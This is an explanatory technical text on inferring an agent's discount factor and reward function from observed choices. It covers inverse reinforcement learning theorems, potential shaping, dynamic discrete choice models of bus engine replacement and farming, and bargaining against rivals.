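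One way to choose is to pick any value of γ that fits. This is arbitrary, since 0.6 leads to taking the 5 and 0.88 to waiting. A more cautious way is to limit the worst possible loss. Taking the 5 loses at most 0.83, if γ is 0.9, while waiting could lose 4, if γ is 0.5, so the cautious choice is to take the 5. A third way is to average over the possible values. If every γ in the range is equally likely, waiting is worth about 3 on average, which again favours the 5. Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging because they consider the first approach too optimistic and the second potentially too conservative.

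An observer who only wants to forecast the agent's choice needs a probability, which depends heavily on what the observer treats as equally likely. If all values of γ from 0.5 to 0.9 are equally likely, the agent has an 89 per cent chance of taking the 5. But the observer could just as reasonably spread the probability evenly over 1/(1 − γ), the value of receiving 1 at every step, which runs from 2 to 10. The chance then falls to 61 per cent. Lazzati and Metelli find a similar problem with rewards. Giving equal weight to every reward function in a seemingly neutral set makes some policies more likely than others.

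### Twenty environments in a row

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues tested how quickly the ranges narrow around γ by simulating an agent with a γ of 0.9 in 20 successive environments. After each environment, they kept only the values of γ that fitted every policy so far. They ran the simulation with environments of four sizes.

| States | Actions | Inferred range of γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.90 to 0.90 |
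| 20 | 5 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.90 to 0.90 |

The limits are rounded to two decimal places, so "0.90 to 0.90" means a very narrow range, not an exact value. The smallest and largest environments gave the narrowest ranges, so the width of the range has no simple relationship with environment size in these results. Any of the four ranges would settle the choice between a reward of 5 now and 8 in three steps, because they all lie above 0.855. The two wider ranges would not settle the choice between 9 now and 10 at the next step.

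The simulation shows that an observer can closely estimate γ under ideal conditions. The agent was a program with optimal policies and a γ that was constant by design, and the observer knew the rewards. The results therefore can't show whether people or animals have a constant γ.

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues also did not measure how accurate the predictions are. An environment with 50 states and 7 actions could have several boundaries between 0.87 and 0.91, and the observer could not predict the agent's action in the affected states. They could have measured accuracy by predicting each policy in advance and counting the states in which the agent acted as predicted. They leave to future work the use of γ in transfer learning, where a program applies what it learned in one task to another.

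Mistakes within such a narrow range would usually lose the agent little reward. If γ is between 0.87 and 0.91, a reward of 10 at the next step is worth between 8.7 and 9.1 now, so an agent offered 9 now instead loses at most 0.3 by choosing wrongly. Someone choosing on the agent's behalf may not mind an error of that size, but someone predicting the agent's choice would still have predicted it wrongly.

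### What the prediction assumes

The prediction that the agent from the fork will wait for 10 instead of taking 4 now depends on four main assumptions:

- The agent has the same γ in both environments. If its γ is 0.6 at the fork but 0.3 when the new offer arrives, it will take the 4.
- The steps have the same length, or the observer converts γ from one length to the other.
- The observer knows the rewards as the agent values them. If the agent values an amount by its square root, then 10 is worth only 1.6 times as much as 4, and the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.63. An agent with γ = 0.55 would take the long route at the fork and then take the 4.
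- The agent chooses at least nearly optimally in both environments.

The last assumption matters for both the observed choice and the new one, because a careless agent may make a mistake in either. If the agent tolerates losing up to 10 per cent of the best available value, taking the long route shows only that its γ is at least 0.47. In the new choice, it could settle for the 4 only if its γ were 0.44 or less, so the observer can still predict that it will wait. The other observation no longer gives an upper limit on γ, because an agent with this tolerance could take 9 now over 10 at the next step whatever its γ.

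The agent must also understand the new environment. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues assume that the agent learns the best policy before the environment changes again. A newly arrived agent may act on mistaken beliefs about what its actions do, and a correct γ would not help an observer predict those mistakes.

Finally, the method assumes that the agent cares only about the expected discounted sum of rewards, not risk. If the long route yields no reward half the time, an agent indifferent to risk takes it when γ is above 0.67, but a cautious agent with a γ of 0.7 might prefer the certain reward. The observer cannot always correct for this by moving the boundaries. According to *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (2024), the values of a risk-sensitive agent's policies need not be ratios of polynomials in γ, and its only optimal policies may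 change over time, so there may be no fixed optimal policy for each region.

### Predicting a rival

The same reasoning applies to the two-player game from Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues. The first player sets a recurring sum at 1 ("up") or 2 ("down"). The second player then either puts off payment and pays that sum at every later step, or pays 1 now and receives the sum at every later step.

If the recurring sum is c, putting off payment costs the second player cγ/(1 − γ), and paying now costs 1 − cγ/(1 − γ). Paying now is cheaper when γ is above 1/(1 + 2c), which is 1/3 after "up" and 1/5 after "down". The next table shows what each move is then worth to a first player with γ = 0.9, counting from the second player's turn.

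| Second player's γ | Worth of "up" to first player | Worth of "down" to first player | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/5 | 9 | 18 | Down |
| Between 1/5 and 1/3 | 9 | −17 | Up |
| Above 1/3 | −8 | −17 | Up |

The first player only needs to know whether the second player's γ is above or below 1/5. If the second player has taken the long route at the fork, its γ is at least 0.5, and the first player should choose "up". But a patient second player would prefer the first player to choose "down", which gives the second player 2 a step instead of 1. If the second player knows it is being watched by the first, it could gain by acting impatient beforehand.

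In *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games*, Armstrong, Park and colleagues (2024) estimated road users' discount factors (γ) from their movements, including those of two pedestrians and two drivers at a real junction in Germany. Their model reproduced the movements with errors about a third smaller on average than those of a model that assumed γ = 1. Some improvement is unsurprising, since their model had more parameters to fit. The comparison was within single encounters, so it did not test whether a driver's γ stays the same at another junction. In a simulated crossing with two delivery robots, the exact discount factors hardly mattered as long as they were similar and both above about 0.5.

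In bargaining, the theoretical value of knowing a rival's γ is large. When two players take turns to propose how to split a sum, and each round of delay makes it worth less to them, a standard result by the economist Ariel Rubinstein gives the proposer a share of

(1 − γ_rival)/(1 − γ_own γ_rival)

A proposer with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 should get 91 per cent against a rival with a γ of 0.5, but only 53 per cent against one with a γ of 0.9. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes a program for a bargaining competition that used the formula behind these figures and inferred the rival's γ from its demands. At first, a single odd demand could move the estimate from 0.82 to 0.92 and lead the program to concede far too much, so Arnold made the program respond more cautiously.

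In simulated bargaining against 11 types of opponent, inferring the opponent's discount factor made almost no difference to the program's results. The program scored 0.238 on average when it estimated the discount factor and 0.234 when it used a fixed guess, a difference within the noise. Many opponents did not bargain as the formula assumes, so even a good estimate might not have predicted their behaviour. The program also kept its demands between 30 and 70 per cent of the sum, which limited how much a better estimate could change them.

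## What goes wrong when the agent's rewards are unknown too?

An agent gives up a reward of 1 now for a prize that arrives at the next step. If the prize is worth 1.3 to the agent, a discount factor γ of 0.95 explains the choice, because waiting is worth 0.95 × 1.3, or about 1.24. But a γ of 0.5 explains it just as well if the prize is worth 3, because waiting is then worth 1.5. An observer who doesn't know how much the agent values the prize can't tell whether it waited because it is patient or because it wants the prize a lot.

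The two explanations lead to different predictions if the delay changes. Suppose the prize takes three steps to arrive. It is worth 0.95³ × 1.3, or 1.11, to the first agent, so that agent still waits. It is worth 0.5³ × 3, or 0.375, to the second agent, so that agent takes the reward of 1 instead.

Algorithm 1 and the prediction rule avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows the rewards. If the prize is worth an unknown amount x, the original choice shows only that γx is at least 1. Any γ above 0 satisfies that for a large enough x, so the choice alone doesn't narrow down γ. Knowing γ wouldn't be enough to predict the new choice either, because that choice also depends on x. An agent with a γ of 0.95 would wait one step for a prize worth 1.1, but would wait three steps only for a larger prize.

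Watching a whole policy does not remove the difficulty, because different rewards can explain the same policy at another γ.

### Potential shaping

Some changes to the rewards have no effect on an agent's choices at one value of γ but a large effect at another. The best known is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), the state's potential, and changes the reward for taking action a in state s and landing in state s′ from R to

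R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives an extra γΦ(s′) when it enters a state and pays back Φ(s′) when it leaves, one step later. Since it discounts the later payment by γ, the two cancel. Over a whole path, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as n grows. Every policy's return therefore falls by Φ(s₀), and the agent ranks the policies as it did before.

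Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that only two other kinds of change have this property. One is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. The other is to redistribute an action's reward among the states it may lead to, while keeping the average reward the same. Any two reward functions that rank all policies alike differ by some combination of these changes and potential shaping.

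The bus manager example shows that potential shaping can hide a great deal. With a γ of 0.9, the manager services a low-mileage engine and replaces a high-mileage one. We can then assign a potential of −1 to the high-mileage state and 0 to the low-mileage state.

| Engine | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage | Keep | 1 | 0.55 on average |
| Low mileage | Service | 0.6 | 0.6 |
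| High mileage | Keep | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| High mileage | Replace | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A manager with a γ of 0.9 ranks all the policies in the same order under either set of rewards. But under the shaped rewards, servicing and replacing also give the highest immediate rewards, so even a manager who ignored the future would choose them. They are the best actions for every γ from 0 up to 1. An observer who knew the original rewards could conclude from this behaviour that γ was at least 0.73, but one who thought the shaped rewards equally plausible could conclude nothing about γ, because the manager might be choosing these actions only for their immediate rewards.

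### What happens under a different discount factor

The cancellation works only if the agent discounts by the same γ that appears in the shaping formula. Suppose it discounts by γ₂ instead. It still receives γΦ(s′) on entering a state, but the payment on leaving is now worth γ₂Φ(s′) at the time of entry. This leaves (γ − γ₂)Φ(s′) for each state the agent enters, so the value of a policy changes by

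−Φ(s₀) + (γ − γ₂)[Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …]

The sum in brackets depends on which states the agent visits, so it can change how the agent ranks policies. Multiplying every potential by 1,000 still doesn't affect how an agent with the original γ ranks them, but it makes the leftover term 1,000 times as large. Large enough potentials will therefore make this term outweigh the agent's real rewards, however close γ₂ is to γ.

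*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with three states. The agent can go straight from the first state to the last, or make a detour through the middle one. Giving the middle state a potential of X raises the reward for entering it by γX and lowers the reward for leaving it by X. When the agent discounts by γ₂ instead of γ, this changes the value of the detour by (γ − γ₂)X.

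Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1, while the detour gives 0 on its first step and 2 on its second. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes the detour because its discounted value is 1.8. The table shows how shaping with γ = 0.9 affects the detour.

| X | Reward on first step | Reward on second step | Worth of detour at γ = 0.90 | Worth of detour at γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
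| 10 | 9 | −8 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| 100 | 90 | −98 | 1.80 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 900 | −998 | 1.80 | −8.18 |

An observer who sees the agent take the detour and knows that its γ is 0.9 still can't rule out any of these rows. If the observer then uses the inferred rewards to plan a route with a γ of 0.91, the rewards in the first two rows lead to the detour and those in the last two lead to the direct route.

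### The transfer theorems

Skalse and Abate's theorems concern inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which an observer infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The observer needs a model of how rewards produce behaviour. The simplest model is that the agent always acts optimally, and another common one, Boltzmann rationality, is that it takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. Under either model, many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate ask whether all the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour in one setting also make the same behaviour optimal in another.

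Let f(R, γ) be the behaviour that the model predicts for an agent with reward function R and discount factor γ, and let Opt(R, γ) be the set of optimal policies. Theorem 54 is that for any two different discount factors γ₁ and γ₂,

f(R₁, γ₁) = f(R₂, γ₁) does not guarantee Opt(R₁, γ₂) = Opt(R₂, γ₂)

This result holds for every model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including the standard ones. The only exception is an environment where, in each state, all actions have the same chances of leading to each next state. The agent then never has to trade reward now for a better position later, so its discount factor doesn't affect its choices.

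Theorem 52 is the corresponding result for a change in the transition probabilities, τ. The other theorems are about how far apart the reward functions can be, or about an observer who assumes the wrong γ.

| Theorem | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | Transition probabilities: τ₁ when observing, τ₂ when using the rewards | Reward functions that fit the same behaviour can have different optimal policies |
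| 53 | As in Theorem 52 | Their distance can come as close as one likes to the maximum of 1 |
| 54 | Discount factor: γ₁ when observing, γ₂ when using the rewards | Reward functions that fit the same behaviour can have different optimal policies |
| 55 | As in Theorem 54 | Their distance can come as close as one likes to the maximum of 1 |
| 63 | The observer assumes γ₁, but the agent has γ₂ | The inferred rewards may have the wrong optimal policies, whatever γ₃ the observer plans with |

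To calculate the distance in Theorems 53 and 55, Skalse and Abate first remove from each reward function whatever potential shaping and redistribution could have added. They then scale what is left to a length of 1, because doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's choices, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in exactly the opposite order. Up to constant factors, it also measures the most reward that someone could lose by pursuing one function when the other was the true one.

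A distance of 1 can be less serious than it sounds, because it may come from a single choice. If the agent's only decision in the three-state example is which route to take, two reward functions that each favour a route must either agree or disagree completely. At γ = 0.91, the distance between the first and second rows of the table is 0, and between the first and third it is 1.

When transition probabilities change, the trouble comes instead from redistribution. Potential shaping is harmless here because its terms cancel along every path the agent could take. Skalse and Abate imagine an agent on a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function might give 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further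 left. Another might give 2 for a diagonal move to the right but −1 for a straight one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down, so an observer could never tell them apart. Once the floor is dry and every move goes straight, an agent with the first function heads right and an agent with the second heads left.

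The floor doesn't have to change this much. If the probabilities shift only slightly, there is still a pair of reward functions that disagree, but their rewards have to be larger, just as X has to be larger when the change in γ is small.

Theorem 63 matters to anyone who assumes a value of γ and then estimates the rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that it can be hard to work out afterwards which γ produced a given policy. In the opening example, an observer who assumes a γ of 0.95 might infer that the prize is worth 1.3. If the agent's γ is really 0.5, the observer will wrongly predict that the agent would wait three steps. By their Theorem 74, however small the error in γ, the inferred rewards are not guaranteed to be within a distance of 0.5 of the true ones.

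### How much the theorems rule out

These worst-case results prove that a badly wrong reward function can fit the behaviour, but not that an observer is likely to choose one. In the three-state example, the prediction changes only with rewards that few observers would take seriously as an explanation, something like 90 for entering the middle state and −98 for leaving it, when the direct route gives 1.

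An observer who can limit the size of the potentials can also limit the damage. If no potential is larger than B in either direction, the leftover term is at most

|γ − γ₂| × B/(1 − γ₂)

For γ = 0.90 and γ₂ = 0.91, this is about 0.11B. With potentials of up to 1, the term could raise one policy's value by about 0.11 and lower another's by the same amount, so a mistake of 0.01 in γ could reverse their order only if their values were within about 0.22 of each other. Skalse and Abate suggest asking how likely a large error is when some reward functions are more probable than others, but leave most of that analysis to future work.

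According to Skalse and Abate, every true reward function has a misleading counterpart that fits the same behaviour. Knowing that the agent's true reward function is an ordinary one therefore does not help unless the observer also has grounds for excluding the counterpart.

The theorems also concern reusing inferred rewards elsewhere. If the model of behaviour is right and neither γ nor the transition probabilities change, the ambiguity does no harm. An observer of a Boltzmann-rational agent can recover its full ranking of policies, because the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is. Theorems 54 and 55 apply when someone plans with a different γ from the agent's, for example an engineer who gives a robot rewards inferred from a person, but not when an observer who knows an agent's γ forecasts what the same agent will do next. Theorems 52 and 53 still apply to such an observer if actions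 have different consequences in the new environment, and Theorem 63 applies to an observer who has misjudged γ.

None of this affects an observer who knows the rewards, and Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues assume such an observer. Partial knowledge can help too. If the observer knows that only one transition in the environment carries any reward, potential shaping cannot turn one candidate into another, and Theorems 54 and 55 no longer apply. Theorems 52 and 53 no longer apply if the observer knows that rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. But even when a theorem doesn't apply, the observer's prediction can still be wrong. In the opening example, the prize is the only reward the observer is unsure about, yet the observer can't separate its value from γ without further observations or assumptions.

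### Predictions that survive

If the immediate offer in the opening example falls from 1 to 0.8, both agents still wait for the prize at the next step, so the observer can predict the new choice without knowing which explanation is right.

Economists call a hypothetical change of this kind a counterfactual, and say it is identified if every model that fits the data predicts the same behaviour after the change. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that a counterfactual can be identified even when the agent's rewards are not.

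Kalouptsidi and colleagues give an example of each kind of counterfactual from American farming, where landowners decide each year whether to plant crops. One is a lasting change in the returns from crops, and the other is a rise in the cost of replanting them, similar to a fertiliser tax. They compared two models. One followed earlier work by Paul Scott in setting some of the costs of switching land between uses to zero, while the other used farmland resale prices to estimate those costs. Both models predicted the same long-run response to crop returns, so Scott's assumption did not affect that prediction, even though Kalouptsidi and colleagues rejected it based on the resale prices. The models disagreed about the effect of higher replanting costs, and could even differ on whether planting would increase or decrease.

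The reason lies in how much the data leave open. In this kind of model, unobserved influences make choices partly random, so the observer sees how often the agent takes each action in each state. With A actions and X states, there are AX rewards to find but only (A − 1)X independent frequencies. The observer can therefore choose the rewards of one action, J, freely in every state and still fit the data perfectly. The rewards of any other action a then follow from

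q_a = M_a q_J + b_a, where M_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

As before, q_a and P_a are the rewards and transition probabilities of action a. The term b_a comes from the observed frequencies, γ and the transition probabilities. After a change, the same equation holds with a new value of b_a, which determines the new behaviour. If the change adds known amounts g_a and g_J to the rewards, the new value is

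b_a + g_a − M_a g_J

The unknown rewards q_J have dropped out, so the observer can predict the new behaviour without them. If the transition probabilities change instead, and M_a becomes M̃_a, the new value is

b_a + (M_a − M̃_a)q_J

This expression still contains the unknown rewards, so the counterfactual is generally not identified. The same formula applies when γ changes. M_a has the same value at two different discount factors only if P_a = P_J, meaning the two actions have the same consequences. This is the exception in Theorem 54, which Skalse and Abate derived by a different method.

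Percentage changes are harder to predict than fixed ones, because the observer has to know what the percentage applies to. A 60 per cent increase would lower the reward for replacing an engine from −0.5 to −0.8 in the original version of the bus example, but raise it from 0.5 to 0.8 in the shaped version. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulation of firms entering and leaving a market, where the government paid a fixed percentage of the cost of entry. A model that wrongly set the firms' fixed costs to zero matched their past behaviour perfectly but exaggerated the effect of the subsidy. A model that wrongly set the resale value of their assets to zero could even get the direction of the effect wrong.

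All these results assume that the observer knows γ. This matters in the bus example, where three managers all service low-mileage engines and replace high-mileage ones. The first has the original rewards and a γ of 0.9, the second has the shaped rewards and the same γ, and the third has the shaped rewards and a γ of 0. The second and third get 0.55 for keeping a low-mileage engine, whatever happens to it next.

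| Change | Original rewards, γ = 0.9 | Shaped rewards, γ = 0.9 | Shaped rewards, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing an engine costs 0.3 more | Still replaces worn engines | Still replaces worn engines | Keeps worn engines |
| Unserviced low-mileage engines wear out one time in ten, not one in two | Stops servicing | Still services | Still services |

An observer who knows that γ is 0.9 can predict the response to the higher cost without knowing which rewards are right, because the first two managers respond alike, but can't predict the response to more reliable engines, because the two managers respond differently to that change. If γ is also unknown, the third manager is another possible explanation, and even the response to the higher cost is uncertain. An economist who fixes γ at 0.95 by convention will still get a definite forecast for a change like this one, but the forecast will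 depend partly on that choice.

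## What observations can separate impatience from rewards?

An observer can sometimes work out an agent's discount factor γ, without knowing how much the agent values a prize, by changing how long the prize takes to arrive. Suppose many agents with the same γ and the same rewards each choose once between an immediate reward and a later prize. When the prize arrives after one step, 73 per cent of them wait for it. When it takes two steps, 55 per cent wait, and when it takes three, 39 per cent do. In the model economists use for such choices, these percentages imply a γ of 0.8, even if the observer doesn't know the value of either reward.

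### Turning frequencies into values

Economists call the model dynamic discrete choice. John Rust used it in 1987 to study how Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses, decided when to replace their engines. In this model, an action's reward combines an ordinary reward, which depends on the state and the action, with a private shock, which the agent knows when it chooses but the observer never sees. For example, a manager might keep a worn engine this month because the mechanic is ill.

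Each action gets a new, independent shock in every period. The standard version draws the shocks from a distribution called type I extreme value, which keeps the algebra simple. Let Q(a) be the value of action a without its shock, that is, its ordinary reward plus γ times the expected worth of the next state. The agent takes the action with the highest Q plus shock. If there are two actions and the agent takes the first with probability p, then

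ln[p/(1 − p)] = Q(1) − Q(0)

The left-hand side is the log odds of the first action. They are 0 if the agent takes each action half the time and 1 if it takes the first 73 per cent of the time. If the agent always chose the better action, its choices would reveal only which Q was larger. Because the shocks sometimes lead it to choose the other action, the choice frequencies also reveal the size of the difference between the two Q values.

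In the opening example, let x be the value of the prize and y the value of the immediate reward.

| Delay of the prize | Share who wait | Log odds of waiting | Log odds in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 73% | 1.00 | γx − y |
| Two steps | 55% | 0.20 | γ²x − y |
| Three steps | 39% | −0.44 | γ³x − y |

The log odds of waiting fall by 0.80 and then by 0.64. Subtracting one row from the next removes the immediate reward, y, and the second fall is γ times the first, so γ is 0.64/0.80, or 0.8. The prize is then worth 5 and the immediate reward 3. Two delays would not have been enough to determine γ, because a γ of 0.5, with a prize worth 3.2 and an immediate reward of 0.6, also fits the first two rows exactly. The third row rules out this alternative, which predicts that 45 per cent will wait three steps.

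The model also links frequencies to the worth of a state. Before the agent knows its shocks, a state is worth

V = Q(a) − ln p(a)

for any action a that it might take there. The last term is the value of being free to do something else, which is large if the agent rarely takes action a.

Computer scientists often assume instead that the agent deliberately varies its actions, and they add a bonus for this variation to its rewards. Rawat and Rust show that this assumption leads to the same formulas, so results about one model usually carry over to the other.

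### Why one environment leaves γ open

The prize example worked because the observer changed the delay and kept the rewards the same. Without such a change, even an observer who knew the frequencies perfectly could learn nothing about γ from them.

Suppose an engine can have low, medium or high mileage. If the manager keeps the engine, its mileage rises one level by the next period, unless it is already high. If the manager replaces it, the next period starts with a low-mileage engine. The manager replaces 10 per cent of low-mileage engines, 20 per cent of medium-mileage ones and 50 per cent of high-mileage ones. The observer sets the reward for replacing to 0 and measures the rewards for keeping relative to it.

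Replacing has the same value, R, at every mileage. By the formula for V, the three states are worth R + 2.30, R + 1.61 and R + 0.69. The log odds of keeping a low-mileage engine are 2.20, so keeping it is worth R + 2.20. Of this, γ(R + 1.61) comes from having a medium-mileage engine in the next period, and the rest must be the immediate reward. Since R equals γ(R + 2.30), the observer can calculate that reward for any γ.

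| Assumed γ | Reward for keeping at low mileage | At medium mileage | At high mileage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.54 | 2.19 | 0.80 |
| 0.885 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 1.42 |
| 0.95 | 2.86 | 2.92 | 1.53 |

Every row reproduces the manager's behaviour exactly. In the first row, the manager ignores the future and replaces half the worn engines because keeping and replacing earn the same now. In the last row, the manager gives up 1.53 now to replace a worn engine for the sake of later periods.

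For any γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, the observer can fix the rewards of one action and find rewards for the others that reproduce the frequencies. Abbring and Daljord trace this general result to Rust (1994) and to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). Watching more buses makes the frequencies more precise but doesn't eliminate any of the rows.

### Assuming that two rewards are equal

An observer can choose between the rows by assuming something about the rewards. For example, if a medium-mileage engine is assumed to run as well as a low-mileage one, so that keeping either earns the same reward, only the row with γ = 0.885 fits.

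The observer can also get this value without the table. If the immediate rewards are the same at low and medium mileage, the manager can be more willing to replace a medium-mileage engine only because of what comes next. The log odds of keeping the engine are 0.81 lower at medium mileage than at low mileage, and the next state is worth 0.92 less, so 0.81 = 0.92γ.

Economists call such an assumption an exclusion restriction, because it excludes something (here, the difference between low and medium mileage) from the immediate reward while letting it affect the future. Abbring and Daljord show that each restriction of this kind gives an equation in which γ is the only unknown. For an action whose reward is the same in two states, the equation is

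Δ = γD(I − γP_K)⁻¹m

Here Δ is the difference between the two states in the log odds of taking the action instead of a reference action K, which in the bus example is replacing the engine. P_K contains the transition probabilities under K, and m lists −ln p(K) for every state. Taking the action instead of K changes the probability of reaching each next state, and D is the difference in that change between the two starting states. The observer has to know the reward for K up to a constant.

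The bus equation was simpler because replacing an engine removes the effect of its history. In general, γ appears twice, and the equation can have several solutions. A low γ multiplied by a large difference in future prospects can explain the same behaviour as a high γ multiplied by a small difference. In an example with three states, Abbring and Daljord find that γ could be 0.34 or 0.95. They prove that the number of solutions is finite once the observer rules out values very close to 1. There are at most n solutions if repeating the reference action for n steps removes the effect of the earlier choice.

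When one restriction allows two values of γ, a second can show which is correct. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, which uses exact frequencies, one restriction allows 0.17 and 0.90 and a second allows 0.07 and 0.90, so γ must be 0.90. When they added sampling noise, one restriction gave 0.25 and 0.68 and the other gave 0.16 and 0.91, so 0.90 was no longer clearly the answer. They therefore advise estimating the whole set of possible values rather than a single value.

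Under one American drug insurance plan, patients paid 25 per cent of their drug costs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who looked ahead would cut back when spending got close to $2,510, while one who ignored the future would wait until reaching it. To infer the discount factor γ from this difference, an observer can assume that a given prescription is worth the same to the patient at any level of spending below the threshold. Abbring and Daljord find this assumption plausible, but more than one value of γ may still fit the patient's choices.

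The estimate depends on the restriction. If keeping a medium-mileage engine really earns 0.2 less than keeping a low-mileage one, the manager's γ is 0.67, not 0.885. Sometimes an observer can tell that a restriction is false because no γ between 0 and 1 satisfies the equation. But if some γ does, the frequencies fit perfectly whether or not the restriction is true, so the observer has to defend it on other grounds. Abbring and Daljord's examples show which values of γ an observer could recover, but don't include predictions of choices in a changed environment.

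### Watching choices change as time passes

Like mileage in the bus example, the date can help separate impatience from rewards. A firm whose contract is about to end may have less to gain from repairing a machine than one with years to go, although the repair costs both the same. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, Liu and Lin (2026) work out the conditions under which changes in behaviour over time reveal γ, even if the observer doesn't know what the machine is worth after the last observed date.

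In their simplest example, a machine is either in good condition or worn. Without a repair, it will be worn in the next period with probability 0.25 if it is good now and 0.75 if it is worn. A repair lowers both probabilities by 0.20. The observer knows these probabilities and sees how often firms repair at three dates.

| Date | Share repaired in good condition | Share repaired when worn |
|---|---|---|
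| 1 | 25.15% | 57.67% |
| 2 | 27.19% | 60.23% |
| 3 | 33.63% | 67.26% |

Repairs become more common here because the example makes a good machine especially valuable after date 3. The observer doesn't need to know that.

Let Gₜ be the advantage of having a good machine instead of a worn one at date t. A repair at date t raises the chance of that advantage in the next period by 0.20. If b is the immediate reward for repairing compared with not repairing, the log odds of repair are

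Lₜ = b + 0.2γGₜ₊₁

The immediate reward is the same at every date, so subtracting one date from another removes it:

L₁ − L₂ = 0.2γ(G₂ − G₃)

L₂ − L₃ = 0.2γ(G₃ − G₄)

With only the first equation, the observer could explain the change in behaviour with any γ by adjusting G₂ − G₃. The third date helps because the advantages at successive dates are linked. A machine that is good now is more likely to be good in the next period than a worn one, by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The formula for V therefore gives

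G₂ − G₃ = (k₂ − k₃) + 0.5γ(G₃ − G₄)

where kₜ is the difference between a good and a worn machine in −ln(1 − p), and p is the probability of repair at date t. The observer can calculate kₜ from the table. Substituting this into the first equation, and then using the second to replace G₃ − G₄, leaves

L₁ − L₂ = γ[0.2(k₂ − k₃) + 0.5(L₂ − L₃)]

For a machine in good condition, L₁ − L₂ is −0.1057, L₂ − L₃ is −0.3051 and k₂ − k₃ is 0.1021. The bracket is −0.1321, so γ is 0.1057/0.1321, or 0.80. The figures for worn machines give the same γ.

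More complicated machines can require more dates. Liu and Lin simulated three designs with four states each. With exact choice frequencies, an observer needed three dates to recover γ in one design, four in another and five in the third. With one date fewer, any γ between 0 and 1 fitted. A choice between two actions may reveal only one combination of the four states' future values, so the observer needs later dates to recover the others. If behaviour doesn't change over time, the observer can't recover γ from any number of dates.

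Real observers have samples instead of exact frequencies, so the method needs a great deal of data. In the more informative versions of the three designs, the typical error in γ was 0.055 to 0.060 even with a million simulated histories of seven dates each. In a less informative version of the hardest design, the median 95 per cent confidence set from 10,000 histories covered the whole range that Liu and Lin searched, from 0.02 to 0.98. With a million histories, the set's median length was still 0.74.

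The method also assumes that discounting is steady, that rewards are constant, and that the observer knows or can estimate the transition probabilities. Liu and Lin tested it only by recovering a γ they had chosen, not by predicting behaviour in a new environment.

### Comparing agents in different environments

Even an observer who knows γ may need more information about the rewards, because the data still fit whatever rewards the observer gives to one of the actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe this freedom in another way. The observer can choose any worth v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function will then explain the observed policy. With the shocks scaled as before, it is

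r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

Observing a second agent can remove the freedom if it has the same rewards but a different γ or different transition probabilities. Its behaviour gives a second formula for r(s, a), and the two formulas must agree. With X states and A actions, this gives AX equations for the 2X unknown state values. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments are different enough, the equations determine the rewards up to a constant. The constant doesn't affect choices, so the observer could predict behaviour in any environment with the same states and actions.

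Liu and Lin's machine shows how this works. Suppose two firms have the same rewards and no final date, but their discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, are different and known. Using the same symbols as before, with the subscripts now standing for firms, the observer has

L₁ − L₂ = 0.2(γ₁G₁ − γ₂G₂)

k₁ − k₂ = (1 − ½γ₁)G₁ − (1 − ½γ₂)G₂

The only unknowns are G₁ and G₂, and these two equations have exactly one solution if γ₁ and γ₂ differ. That solution determines the rewards up to a constant.

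In larger environments, the observer needs to test whether the two agents' circumstances differ enough to identify the rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a test that a computer can run. For each action a, the observer places the matrix I − γ₁P_a for the first agent beside I − γ₂P_a for the second, where P_a contains that agent's own transition probabilities, and then stacks the results for all the actions. The observer can recover the rewards up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2X − 1, where X is the number of states and the rank is the number of linearly independent columns.

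Many realistic environments fail this test. If the state includes something that no action can affect, such as the weather, the observer can never recover the full reward function, however many agents there are. An agent that likes sunshine behaves exactly like one that doesn't if neither can change the weather, so the observer may not need to know which kind it is watching.

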